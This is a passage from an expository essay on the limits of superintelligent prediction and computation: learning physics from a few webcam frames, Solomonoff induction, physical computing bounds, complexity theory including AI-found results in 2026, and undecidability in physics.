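An agent could predict participants' answers more accurately than their 81 per cent consistency might suggest. Suppose someone gives one answer nine times in ten and another answer the rest of the time, at random. Two of their answers will match 82 per cent of the time, but an agent that always predicts the usual answer will be right 90 per cent of the time. The participants' consistency also shows that many opinions persist despite the chaos in the brain, since two weeks is more than a million Lyapunov times.

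A model can also be highly accurate with little information about the individual. If 80 per cent of people agree with a statement, a model that predicts "agree" for everyone is right 80 per cent of the time. A stricter test is whether it correctly predicts who will answer higher or lower than other people. In 2025 Peng, Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of Americans who had each answered about 500 questions, and tested them on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only about 0.2 on average. The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's.

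Newer models may do better. But both studies gave the model a small sample of what each person had said, and neither tested whether it could predict how the person would act in an important situation over months or years. They show that a model can predict many of a person's ordinary opinions from a short record, but a simulated person in Turchin's plan would have to do much more.

Inferring facts about someone is often easier than predicting their behaviour. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave language models comments from 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as each writer's location, age, sex and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. In one example, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers associate with Melbourne. The researchers checked the guesses against labels from human readers, who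 could have made mistakes, and used only details that those readers could infer. The comments therefore already contained the information, and the model mainly made it much faster and cheaper to extract.

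## Learning the laws of nature from very few observations

A language model can infer from the words "hook turn" that a driver is in Melbourne because it has already learned the traffic rules of many cities. An agent that knew nothing about the world would first have to learn how it works, starting with the laws of physics. Some people think a superintelligence could work out those laws from almost no data.

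### The claim about a falling apple

The best-known example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's mechanics. He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from a single frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

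In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern, at one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have a grid of 512 by 256 cells, totalling about 4.2 million bits. The average IQ in this world is 140, and scientists spend ten years on each grid. To avoid fooling themselves, they show new students only the first 32 rows and test whether the students' theories predict the rest. By the second grid, they favour the theory that the pictures show objects in five-dimensional space. They learn from the third grid how the objects accelerate. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

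Yudkowsky accepts that what anyone can learn from a given amount of data is limited. One more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit that is uncorrelated with some quantity provides no information about it. But he argues that this limit lies far beyond anything human scientists have achieved.

### Solomonoff's ideal learner

The limit he has in mind comes from a theory of learning that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Each hypothesis is a computer program that produces a sequence of observations. Before seeing any data, the learner gives a program of length L bits a weight of

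2^(−L)

so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, the learner discards programs that would have produced something else. It predicts the next bit by adding up the weights of the surviving programs that produce a 0, and of those that produce a 1.

Suppose the true program has K bits and the learner always predicts the more likely next bit. Each wrong prediction eliminates programs with at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the true program's weight of 2^(−K), so the learner can be wrong at most K times, however long the sequence is.

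The world may also be partly random, in which case the learner needs the right probabilities. For sequences of bits, Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the bound as

Σ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

apart from a small constant. Here Mₜ is the probability that the learner gives to a 1 at step t, μₜ is the true probability, E is the average over possible sequences, and K is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. If that program has 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347. The learner can then expect to be wrong by ten percentage points or more at most 35,000 times, even over an infinite future. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) derives a limit of about 1.4 wrong guesses per bit of program for sequences without randomness, slightly looser than the halving argument gives.

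### What the bound does not promise

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that a program can approach the right weights from below but cannot compute how close it is. Trying every program of up to 1,000 bits would mean starting about 10³⁰¹ of them, some of which never stop, so a physical agent would need shortcuts.

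The bound also limits only the total number of errors, not when they happen. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives the example of a sequence that repeats an image that takes a million bits to describe. The general bound allows up to a million errors, but once the learner has seen the image, it should make very few more, because the program for repeating it is short. Similarly, most of the information in a webcam video's second and third frames is already in the first, so the learner may make most of its errors before it has seen the apple move.

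Three frames may also be too few to outweigh an arbitrary choice of programming language. In a language with a built-in command for general relativity, the theory would take only a few bits to write down. The choice makes little difference over a long sequence, but *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* warns that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary.

The bound is about predictions, and a learner can predict well without finding the true theory, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out. Suppose general relativity takes 100 more bits to write than a rule that apples accelerate downwards at a constant rate. If both predict the frames equally well, the odds against relativity are about 10³⁰ to 1 both before and after the learner watches the video.

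In one sense, Yudkowsky's claim is trivially true of an ideal learner, because it gives every computable theory some weight before it sees the first frame. For a physical agent, the claim depends on whether the frames would give it any reason to pick general relativity out of an enormous number of alternatives.

### What the frames contain

In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued that they would not. titotal takes the claim to mean that three frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. This reading is stronger than Yudkowsky's wording, and titotal accepts that others are possible.

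The agent could still learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move further than marks near its edge, and some marks disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. The agent could infer from this that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame lets it calculate an acceleration, but it can't yet tell whether that acceleration is constant, because a parabola fits any three positions at equally spaced times.

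Later frames of a steady fall add less and less information, so the 21st contains little that the first 20 did not. Higher resolution does not necessarily help either. titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera, which is no better than a toy one if the lens cap is on.

Nothing in the picture shows that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than their attraction does. To explain the fall by attraction, the agent has to suppose a body outside the picture about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. It could more simply suppose that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. According to general relativity, the spaceship and the Earth's surface would look the same from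 inside a small enough room.

titotal also shows readers a picture of an apple and one of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made by programs that include neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An agent with only the pictures would have to take that possibility seriously.

### Relativity and the size of a pixel

Suppose the apple falls one metre from rest and the fall fills the height of a high-definition frame, so each pixel covers about a millimetre. This assumption is generous, because at 30 frames per second an apple has fallen only 22 millimetres by the third frame. The table shows how far each effect moves the apple from where constant acceleration would put it.

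| Effect | Shift after one metre (metres) | Shift in pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air resistance | 3 × 10⁻³ | 3 |
| Gravity growing stronger closer to the Earth | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1/20,000 |
| Relativity | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1/10,000,000,000,000 |

The relativistic shift, for an observer at the starting height, is

5g³t⁴ / (24c²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, t is the time since release and c is the speed of light. It is about a twentieth of the width of a proton. An agent that somehow knew the Earth's mass and radius very precisely could look for a larger effect, since relativity makes g itself about seven parts in ten billion stronger than Newton's formula does. That would move the apple by 0.7 nanometres, still less than a millionth of a pixel.

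All three shifts in the table grow very nearly as t⁴, so a sharper camera would not be enough to tell them apart. On video, an apple that obeys general relativity looks like a Newtonian apple with very slightly more air resistance. Separating the effects requires changing the conditions, for example by pumping out the air. titotal makes the same point about Henry Cavendish, who measured the attraction between metal balls in the 1790s with a specially built balance, shielded from draughts. The main early evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory also came from special observations. Mercury's orbit turned by an extra 43 arcseconds per century, and starlight passing close to the Sun bent by 1.75 arcseconds.

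### How many observations any method needs

The Cramér–Rao bound gives the smallest error an agent can achieve when it estimates a quantity from noisy data. If n independent observations each have Fisher information I, then any estimate that is right on average has

variance ≥ 1 / (nI)

Fisher information measures how strongly the probabilities of the possible data change when the quantity being estimated changes. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ, it is 1/σ² per measurement, so the typical error after n independent measurements is at least σ/√n.

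Suppose software can locate the apple to within a hundredth of a pixel, or ten micrometres, and the agent already knows everything except whether the relativistic shift is there. To reduce the error to the size of the shift, the agent would need about 10²² frames, each showing the apple at the end of a one-metre fall. That is about 13 trillion years of video at 30 frames per second. Under the same assumptions, it would need about 37,000 frames, or 20 minutes of video, to detect that gravity grows stronger towards the Earth. In ordinary air, it would also have to know the air resistance to better than one part in 50,000.

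Fano's inequality, which gave a minimum error rate for the clerk's coin, also gives a minimum number of observations for choosing between separate theories. If N theories are equally likely and each observation supplies at most C bits about which is true, an agent that wants to be wrong no more than a fraction ε of the time needs at least

n ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ N − 1) / C

observations. To pick one theory out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with at most a 10 per cent chance of error, it needs at least 899 bits. A high-definition frame contains about 50 million bits before compression, so in sheer quantity one frame is more than enough, as Yudkowsky suggests. But nearly all of those bits are about other things. If the agent thinks relativity and Newton's theory equally likely, the apple's position in one frame supplies at most about 10⁻²³ of the one bit it needs to decide between them.

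### The case for learning more from the picture

This calculation covers only the apple's motion, but the picture also contains light, colour and texture. Shadows show where the light comes from, and water drops on the apple bend that light. Even a perfect lens blurs each point of light, because light is a wave. At a typical webcam's aperture, the blur is nearly three micrometres wide on the sensor, about the size of a pixel, and wider for red light than for blue. The frame may therefore contain evidence that light is a wave, although flaws in the lens would produce similar blurring.

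An agent that started from waves might guess the equations of electromagnetism, then special relativity, and then general relativity, much as physicists did. Each step would be a guess, because nothing in a still picture shows that light travels at the same speed for every observer. A webcam also reduces the spectrum of light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue. Many different spectra give the same three numbers, so the agent could not see the dark lines that show which atoms are in the Sun.

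Another argument is that an agent could start from the apple's existence and work out which short sets of laws allow stable matter, chemistry, living things and someone who builds a webcam. Newton's mechanics alone probably doesn't. Yudkowsky describes an extreme version, in which a learner with infinite computing power simulates every universe with simple physics and looks for the ones that contain the observations. titotal's computer graphics are a weaker objection to this argument, because the people who made those images had seen real apples and grass. But the argument requires far more computation than any physical agent could have, unless the agent found a way to tell which laws lead to apples without simulating them.

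Defenders of the claim also point out that physical laws are short. Einstein's main equation fits on one line, and a prior based on program length doesn't penalise a theory for being slow to calculate. It is also unclear how much longer general relativity is than Newton's theory for an agent that has already developed the geometry for other reasons. General relativity also explains why all objects fall at the same rate, which Newton's theory has to assume. Seeing two apples fall side by side, rather than just one, would therefore give the agent a reason to consider general relativity.

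But the laws are only part of the program. To predict pixels, the program must also describe the apple, the room, the lens and how the camera turns light into numbers. That description is probably much longer than the laws, and a program that skips the physics can leave out much of it. For example, a program that just moves the red patch down by a growing amount predicts the next frame very well. After three frames, an ideal learner would probably rate something like that far above both Newton's and Einstein's theories.

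Yudkowsky's modest claim could still be true of an agent that had already explored a lot of mathematics and kept a long list of possible laws. But general relativity would be on that list mainly because of the mathematics, and observing the fall would barely raise its rank.

### An AI that has already read the physics

A real AI system would start with background knowledge, because developers train today's models on large amounts of human writing. Solomonoff's theory can include this knowledge by measuring how long a program must be for an agent that already has it. An agent with a physics library could specify general relativity in a few words, such as the title of a textbook. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* recommends using all available scientific knowledge in this way, which also makes the choice of programming language matter much less.

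Prior knowledge also changes the Cramér–Rao calculation. If J measures how precisely the agent already knows a quantity, the lower limit on the agent's average squared error becomes 1/(nI + J) in the simplest case. When J is large, the agent can know the quantity very accurately with no new observations.

An agent that already knows the strength of gravity can use three video frames to answer other questions, such as how big a falling apple is. At 30 frames per second, the apple falls 10.9 millimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. If that difference is 11 pixels, each pixel covers about a millimetre, and the agent can work out the apple's size from its width in pixels. Someone who did not know the strength of gravity could not work out the size from the same frames.

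The knowledge in the library came from observations, and by the data-processing inequality it can't contain more information about nature than those observations did. titotal thinks an AI could have worked out the known laws from the same experiments far faster than humans did, but not without those experiments. Old data may also contain discoveries that scientists have missed, and a superintelligence might find many of them.

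When theories make the same predictions about everything anyone has measured, more reading can help choose between them only by showing that some are inconsistent or needlessly complicated. Theories of quantum gravity, for instance, are expected to differ most clearly at energies about 10¹⁵ times higher than the largest particle collider reaches. A superintelligence might think of a much easier test, but someone would still have to carry it out, unless existing records already contained the result.

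## Limits on computation

An agent with enough data to settle a question still has to compute the answer. Computers are physical objects, so physics limits how fast they can run and how much they can store. Whether those limits matter depends on how much computation the question requires, and for most hard problems nobody has proved how much that is.

### The fastest possible computer

To flip a bit, a computer has to change from one state to a perfectly distinguishable one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that this takes at least

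t = πħ / (2E)

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy. The proof is short. The starting state is a combination of states with definite energies Eₙ, which have probabilities pₙ. After a time t, its overlap with the new state is

Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ)

If the two states are perfectly distinguishable, this sum is zero, so the averages of cos(Eₙt/ħ) and sin(Eₙt/ħ) are both zero. But for any x that is not negative,

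cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Setting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging gives 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), which rearranges to the limit above.

A computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors does not raise the total, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly. Lloyd applies the formula to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If its whole mass were available as energy, E = mc² would be 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

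The computer's maximum entropy limits its memory to about 2 × 10³¹ bits, by Lloyd's estimate. To reach that limit, the kilogram would have to turn into radiation at nearly 600 million degrees. Even with only one error in ten billion operations, correcting errors would produce 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat for the computer to get rid of, about as much as the Sun gives off. For a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates about 10²⁵ bits and 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

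That would be fast enough to simulate a litre of air in real time. The air's molecules collide nearly 10³² times a second, and the computer could perform about 100 million operations for each collision. Memory would be the tighter limit, because the molecules' motion is chaotic. Each collision magnifies an error about 4,000 times, which uses up 12 bits of precision, and each molecule collides seven billion times a second. Even without quantum uncertainty, an exact forecast for one second would need some 2 × 10³³ bits of starting data, a hundred times more than Lloyd's hottest and densest kilogram could store.

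A heavier computer could store more. By the usual formula for black hole entropy, the limit for a litre is about 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits, but reaching that limit would take seven times the mass of the Earth, squeezed until it became a black hole.

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, extends the calculation to everything we could have received a signal from since the Big Bang. If ρ is the average density of matter and t the age of the universe, that region contains energy of about ρc² × (ct)³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives a total of

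ρc⁵t⁴ / ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰

operations. Lloyd ignores factors of two and π, so the figure is good only to within a power of ten or so. The same matter could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too.

### Blind search

In a blind search, testing one candidate reveals nothing about the others. With n unknown bits there are 2ⁿ candidates, and

2⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹²⁰

so a blind search over 400 bits would use up every operation the universe could have performed, even at one operation per candidate. Four hundred bits is about as much as 85 random letters.

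Faster hardware helps very little with brute-force search. At one key per operation, a supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ operations a second could try every 84-bit encryption key in a year. Lloyd's ultimate one-kilogram computer, which is more than 10³² times faster, could try every 193-bit key in the same time, but it would need about 500 million times the present age of the universe to try every 256-bit key.

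A quantum computer can do better with a method Lov Grover published in 1996. The computer starts with an equal combination of all N candidates, each with amplitude 1/√N. Each step reverses the sign of the right candidate's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average, which at first raises the right one by about 2/√N. Probabilities are the squares of amplitudes, so after about (π/4)√N steps a measurement almost certainly gives the right candidate.

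Grover's method would only extend the universe's limit from about 400 bits to about 800, since √(2⁸⁰⁰) is 2⁴⁰⁰. Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum method can search blindly in substantially fewer steps. The steps also have to run in sequence, so dividing the search among 10,000 quantum computers makes it only 100 times faster.

These limits apply only to problems with no structure that the agent can exploit. Recovering the 100 bits that a linear map scrambled earlier would take 2¹⁰⁰ blind guesses, but anyone with all the outputs can recover the bits by solving linear equations. For 400 bits, this takes a few tens of millions of simple steps, which a phone can do in well under a second. A superintelligence would look for such structure before guessing, so in practice we need to know which problems have it.

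### P versus NP

Suppose someone at Facebook has to find 300 users who are all friends with each other, an example from Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. But three billion users can form more than 10²²⁰⁰ groups of 300, and no known method is significantly faster than trying them all.

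Problems in the class P can be solved in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. In the class NP, a proposed solution can be checked that quickly, but finding one may take much longer. For tens of thousands of NP problems, including scheduling, route planning and finding a group of mutual friends, a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all of them. P versus NP is the question of whether such a method exists.

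The P versus NP question was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow is sure that P and NP are different but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine, because a proof would have to show that every possible fast method fails. A reader replied that a proof of the Kepler conjecture also had to cover every possible way to stack spheres, and that mathematicians eventually found one. Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) that he now feels a proof that P and NP are different is "not far".

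Even if P ≠ NP were proved, an able problem-solver could still solve many problems, because the proof would show only that every method is slow on some inputs, and those may never come up. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP is compatible with programs that work well on the problems people care about. Engineers already use such programs to check chip designs by solving puzzles with millions of yes-or-no variables. A proof that P = NP might also change little in practice, since a method could be fast by the formal definition and still be too slow to use.

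Many tasks don't require the best possible answer. In 2006 a group of mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no route was shorter. For a tour of 1.9 million towns around the world, the best known route is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. A delivery company would gain almost nothing from an agent that could find the shortest one.

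For some problems, even a guaranteed approximation is hard. Suppose an organiser has to divide a group of people between two rooms and wants to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. A method from 1995 always separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best division would. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture implies that improving on this guarantee for every possible group, even slightly, is as hard as solving the NP problems exactly. The 87.8 per cent figure is for the worst possible group, though, and the method often does much better on ordinary ones.

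### Simulating molecules

Chemistry is an example of how much an agent can learn from approximations when exact calculation is infeasible. The equation that governs electrons in molecules has been known since 1926. To solve it exactly for a given set of orbitals (the regions electrons can occupy), a computer has to consider every way of distributing the electrons among those orbitals.

A propane molecule has 26 electrons, which can be arranged in 1.3 trillion ways among the 23 orbitals of the smallest standard set. Researchers at Fujitsu reported an exact calculation of this size in 2024. A molecule with twice as many electrons and orbitals would have 3 × 10²⁵ arrangements, about 20 trillion times as many.

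Chemists therefore use approximations. Density functional theory replaces the full description of the electrons with their density at each point in space. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that this density is enough to determine the lowest energy, but nobody knows a practical exact formula for calculating the energy from the density. A slower method, coupled cluster, starts with one main arrangement of the electrons and adds corrections for small groups of them moving together. The table shows typical figures.

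| Method | Extra work for a molecule twice the size | Typical energy error (kilojoules per mole) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Density functional theory | 8 times | 8 to 20 |
| Coupled cluster | 128 times | about 4 or less |
| Exact, starting from propane | 20 trillion times | none for the chosen orbitals |

Chemists call an error of about 4 kilojoules per mole "chemical accuracy". At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed about fivefold, and an error of 12 kilojoules per mole changes it more than a hundredfold. Density functional theory can therefore predict a molecule's shape well and still be badly wrong about how fast it reacts. Coupled cluster is less reliable for molecules with no single main arrangement of electrons, such as many that contain several metal atoms.

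AI has made the approximations faster and more accurate. In 2025 Meta released more than 100 million density-functional calculations, which had taken six billion processor-hours. Networks trained on them estimate energies about 10,000 times faster, but also reproduce the errors in those calculations. To reduce these errors, Microsoft researchers trained a network the same year on more accurate calculations to supply the missing part of the density formula. The resulting formula came close to chemical accuracy on a standard set of small molecules.

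Quantum computers can represent many arrangements of electrons at once, so chemistry is one of their most promising uses. In 2025 a group from IBM and the Japanese institute RIKEN used up to 77 qubits and a supercomputer to study a cluster of iron and sulphur atoms, but the best conventional methods gave a more accurate energy. The standard test case for future quantum computers has been the metal cluster that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia. In *Classical solution of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026), Zhai and colleagues used ordinary computers to estimate the lowest energy of the usual 152-qubit model of this cluster.

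Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that finding the lowest energy of interacting electrons is, in the worst case, probably too hard even for quantum computers. Their proof uses electrons in specially designed magnetic fields, which can encode hard computational problems. Real molecules usually settle into low-energy states by themselves, which suggests that most of them don't encode such problems. An agent designing a drug or a catalyst could also choose among many candidates and avoid those whose energies it could not calculate, and laboratory tests would catch some of its mistakes.

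### Theorems and beliefs in 2026

Researchers often treat a problem as hard because many able people have failed to find a fast method. In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several such questions, which lets researchers compare what experts believed with the answers.

| Statement | Earlier status | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes on the order of n log n steps | widely believed | false |
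| Multiplying two n × n matrices takes hardly more than n² steps | widely conjectured | false |
| 3-SAT takes exponential time | standard assumption | false |
| The permanent has no small algebraic circuits | conjectured | proved |
| Quantum computers need not read exponentially less of a random input | conjectured | proved |
| P ≠ NP | widely believed | open |

The n log n figure goes back to the fast Fourier transform, a 1965 method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, which also underlies the fastest ways to multiply large numbers. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026), who helped find the previous best method, calls OpenAI's October result "utterly ridiculous" because it contradicted what nearly everyone believed, but found it plausible after studying it for two weeks.

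The new method reduced the power of log n from 1 to 1 − 2⁻¹⁸². Even for numbers with 10⁹⁰ digits, that saves about one part in 10⁵⁴. In November OpenAI then proved that the Fourier transform itself takes about n√(log n) operations, and no fewer, in a model that counts only weighted sums of two values. Maier (2026) calculates in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that for a million samples this could reduce the number of operations by at most a factor of four or five. A real program would probably save less, because the model excludes data movement and may use numbers that are awkward to calculate with.

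Many experts expected that the work of multiplying two n × n matrices could grow almost as slowly as n², the number of entries in each, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. OpenAI claims to have proved that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4, which means that doubling n multiplies the minimum work by about 4.8, compared with eight for the school method. If the proof is correct, no superintelligence will find a general method with a lower exponent for very large matrices, although faster methods could still exist at the sizes people use.

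3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of n yes-or-no values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of the values. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve it must grow as 2^(cn) for some positive constant c. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October. According to Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of its internal models found the core of the method without human input. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard.

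The discovery has not yet changed how actual puzzles are solved, though. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables. By Lloyd's estimate, the matter in the universe could store only about 2²⁹⁹ bits. Computer scientists call methods that help only at such sizes "galactic", and Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, thinks most, but not all, of the recent discoveries are of this kind. Someone may still find a practical version.

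Proofs that a problem really is hard have also become easier to find. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products, the same as the determinant but without the minus signs. Those signs make the determinant easy to calculate, because they allow most of the terms to cancel. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains Anthropic's proof that any method for the permanent that uses only addition and multiplication needs at least

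2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

operations, for some positive constant c. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. The best known methods take about 2ⁿ, so the true cost could be anywhere in an enormous range.

The question of the permanent is an algebraic version of P versus NP. Aaronson (2026) says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent, and that the new proof raised it to 96. The proof also weakens Fortnow's reason for expecting a long wait, because it rules out every fast method that only adds and multiplies, though methods for NP problems can do much more than that.

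### Quantum speed-ups and encryption

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that quantum computers gain little from data without any pattern. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (November 2026), the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof it had found with an unreleased Anthropic model.

If a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after reading its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) shows that unless this polynomial is almost constant, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. An ordinary computer can read that bit, work out the simpler polynomial that remains, and repeat the process until the answer is nearly certain. This works for most inputs. If a quantum computer needs 100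 reads, an ordinary one may need some fixed power of 100 on those inputs, but nothing like 2¹⁰⁰.

The theorem counts only the bits read, and working out which bit to read next may take much longer. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, points out that it doesn't affect the best-known quantum speed-ups, such as Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers, which relies on a repeating pattern, and simulations of chemistry and physics. It also doesn't cover problems that require a solution rather than a yes or no, some of which have exponential quantum speed-ups even on random data.

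Shor's method would break much of today's encryption if someone built a large enough quantum computer, so governments and companies have begun to replace that encryption with systems based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. These systems rely on the difficulty of finding short steps between the points. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum method that solves certain problems about lattices with extra structure in quasi-polynomial time. For a problem of size n, quasi-polynomial time can grow faster than any fixed power of n but grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. For example, 2^((log₂ n)²) is about 2⁹⁹ when n is 1,000.

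A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the deployed American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to keep moving to the new systems.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that these systems are safe. A cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key, and P ≠ NP guarantees only that some inputs are hard. Days before Anthropic's announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that it would be astonishing luck if every current system survived the new AI mathematicians. The one-time pad will survive because the ciphertext alone doesn't contain enough information to recover the message. It is reasonable to doubt that a superintelligence could read other encrypted messages today,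 but nobody can prove that it couldn't.

### Systems without a shortcut

Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead without calculating where the Moon will be at every second until then. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if it allows no such shortcut, so that finding its state after a million steps requires working through about a million steps.

Some systems provably cannot always be predicted in a small fraction of the time they take to run. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in 1965 that giving a computer substantially more time lets it solve problems it could not solve before. This would be false if some method could predict what every program will do in a small fraction of the program's running time. Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton like the one in the experiment by Finzi and colleagues, can run any program given the right starting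 row, so its behavior from some starting rows cannot be predicted that quickly either.

For natural systems such as the weather, computational irreducibility, meaning that no shortcut can replace simulating each step, is a conjecture. It would also be a weaker limit than it sounds, because a computer may work through the steps much faster than nature does. Astronomers have simulated billions of years of planetary motion this way.

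An agent may also be able to make useful predictions without computing every detail. In 2004, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some irreducible automata become predictable after coarse-graining. The researchers grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, kept only part of the information about each block, and looked for a simpler rule that the blocks followed. They found such a rule even for Rule 110. An agent cannot use the simpler rule to predict everything about the cells, but it may not need the details that the rule leaves out.

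### Undecidable questions in physics

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. More time or memory would not help. A question like this, which no single method can answer correctly in every case, is called undecidable.

Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that the motion of a single particle can carry out a computation, which makes some questions about its path impossible to answer in general. The particle bounces between flat and curved mirrors, and its positions along two directions, written in binary, each represent half of a computer's memory. The mirrors stretch one direction and squeeze the other, which moves every digit by one place, and small shifts change individual digits. The particle's path then carries out the steps of a program. The particle reaches a particular region only if the program stops,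 and no method can determine whether that will happen for every starting position, even if the position is known exactly.

Others have since found the same property in more familiar systems. In 2021 Robert Cardona and colleagues constructed a flow of an ideal fluid, in a specially curved three-dimensional space, that can run any program. As a result, no general method can tell whether a speck drifting in such a fluid will ever enter a given region. Eva Miranda and Isaac Ramos proved in *Classical billiards can compute* (2025) that a ball bouncing around a flat table can also run any program if the walls have the right shape.

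All these constructions need unlimited precision or space. In a version of Moore's device one metre wide, the 33rd binary digit of the particle's position represents a distance about the width of an atom, and the 116th represents one smaller than the Planck length. A real device could therefore have only a little memory, and a program with limited memory must eventually stop or repeat itself. An agent can in principle always find out which, although it may take far too long.

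Undecidability also applies to an infinite family of cases as a whole. A superintelligence might correctly predict many of Moore's particles, and it could answer any question about the next thousand bounces by calculating them. Only questions about what will ever happen, with no time limit, are undecidable. Whether a bridge will stand for a century is a question about a finite object over a fixed period, and the answer can have a margin of error.

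Random disturbances can even make long-term questions easier to answer. Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas proved in 2012 that for a broad class of systems, adding a little noise makes the long-run statistics computable, even if they were not computable before. The noise erases the fine digits that a device like Moore's uses as memory. It also makes the particle's exact path unpredictable, but an agent could then calculate how often the particle will visit each region.

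## Why no predictor can fully predict a world that contains it

An agent with perfect data and unlimited computing power can still fail to predict a simple machine. Suppose a box has a red light and a green light. Someone types in a prediction of which light will come on, and the box turns on the other one. An agent that has to type in its prediction will be wrong every time. If it works out that typing "red" will turn on the green light and changes its prediction to "green", the red light comes on instead.

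Nothing in deterministic physics rules out such a box. Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that any machine that can take one of two inputs and give one of two outputs can serve as one.

### Why determinism survives

The box turns on the opposite light from the one the agent types in, so the agent's prediction is always wrong. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) compare this agent with an observer outside the universe, such as Laplace's intellect. In a deterministic universe, the starting state fixes both what the agent types and which light comes on. The outside observer's prediction is not an event in the universe, so nothing stops it from matching the light. The agent can only type the prediction that the starting state fixed, and nothing guarantees that it will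 match.

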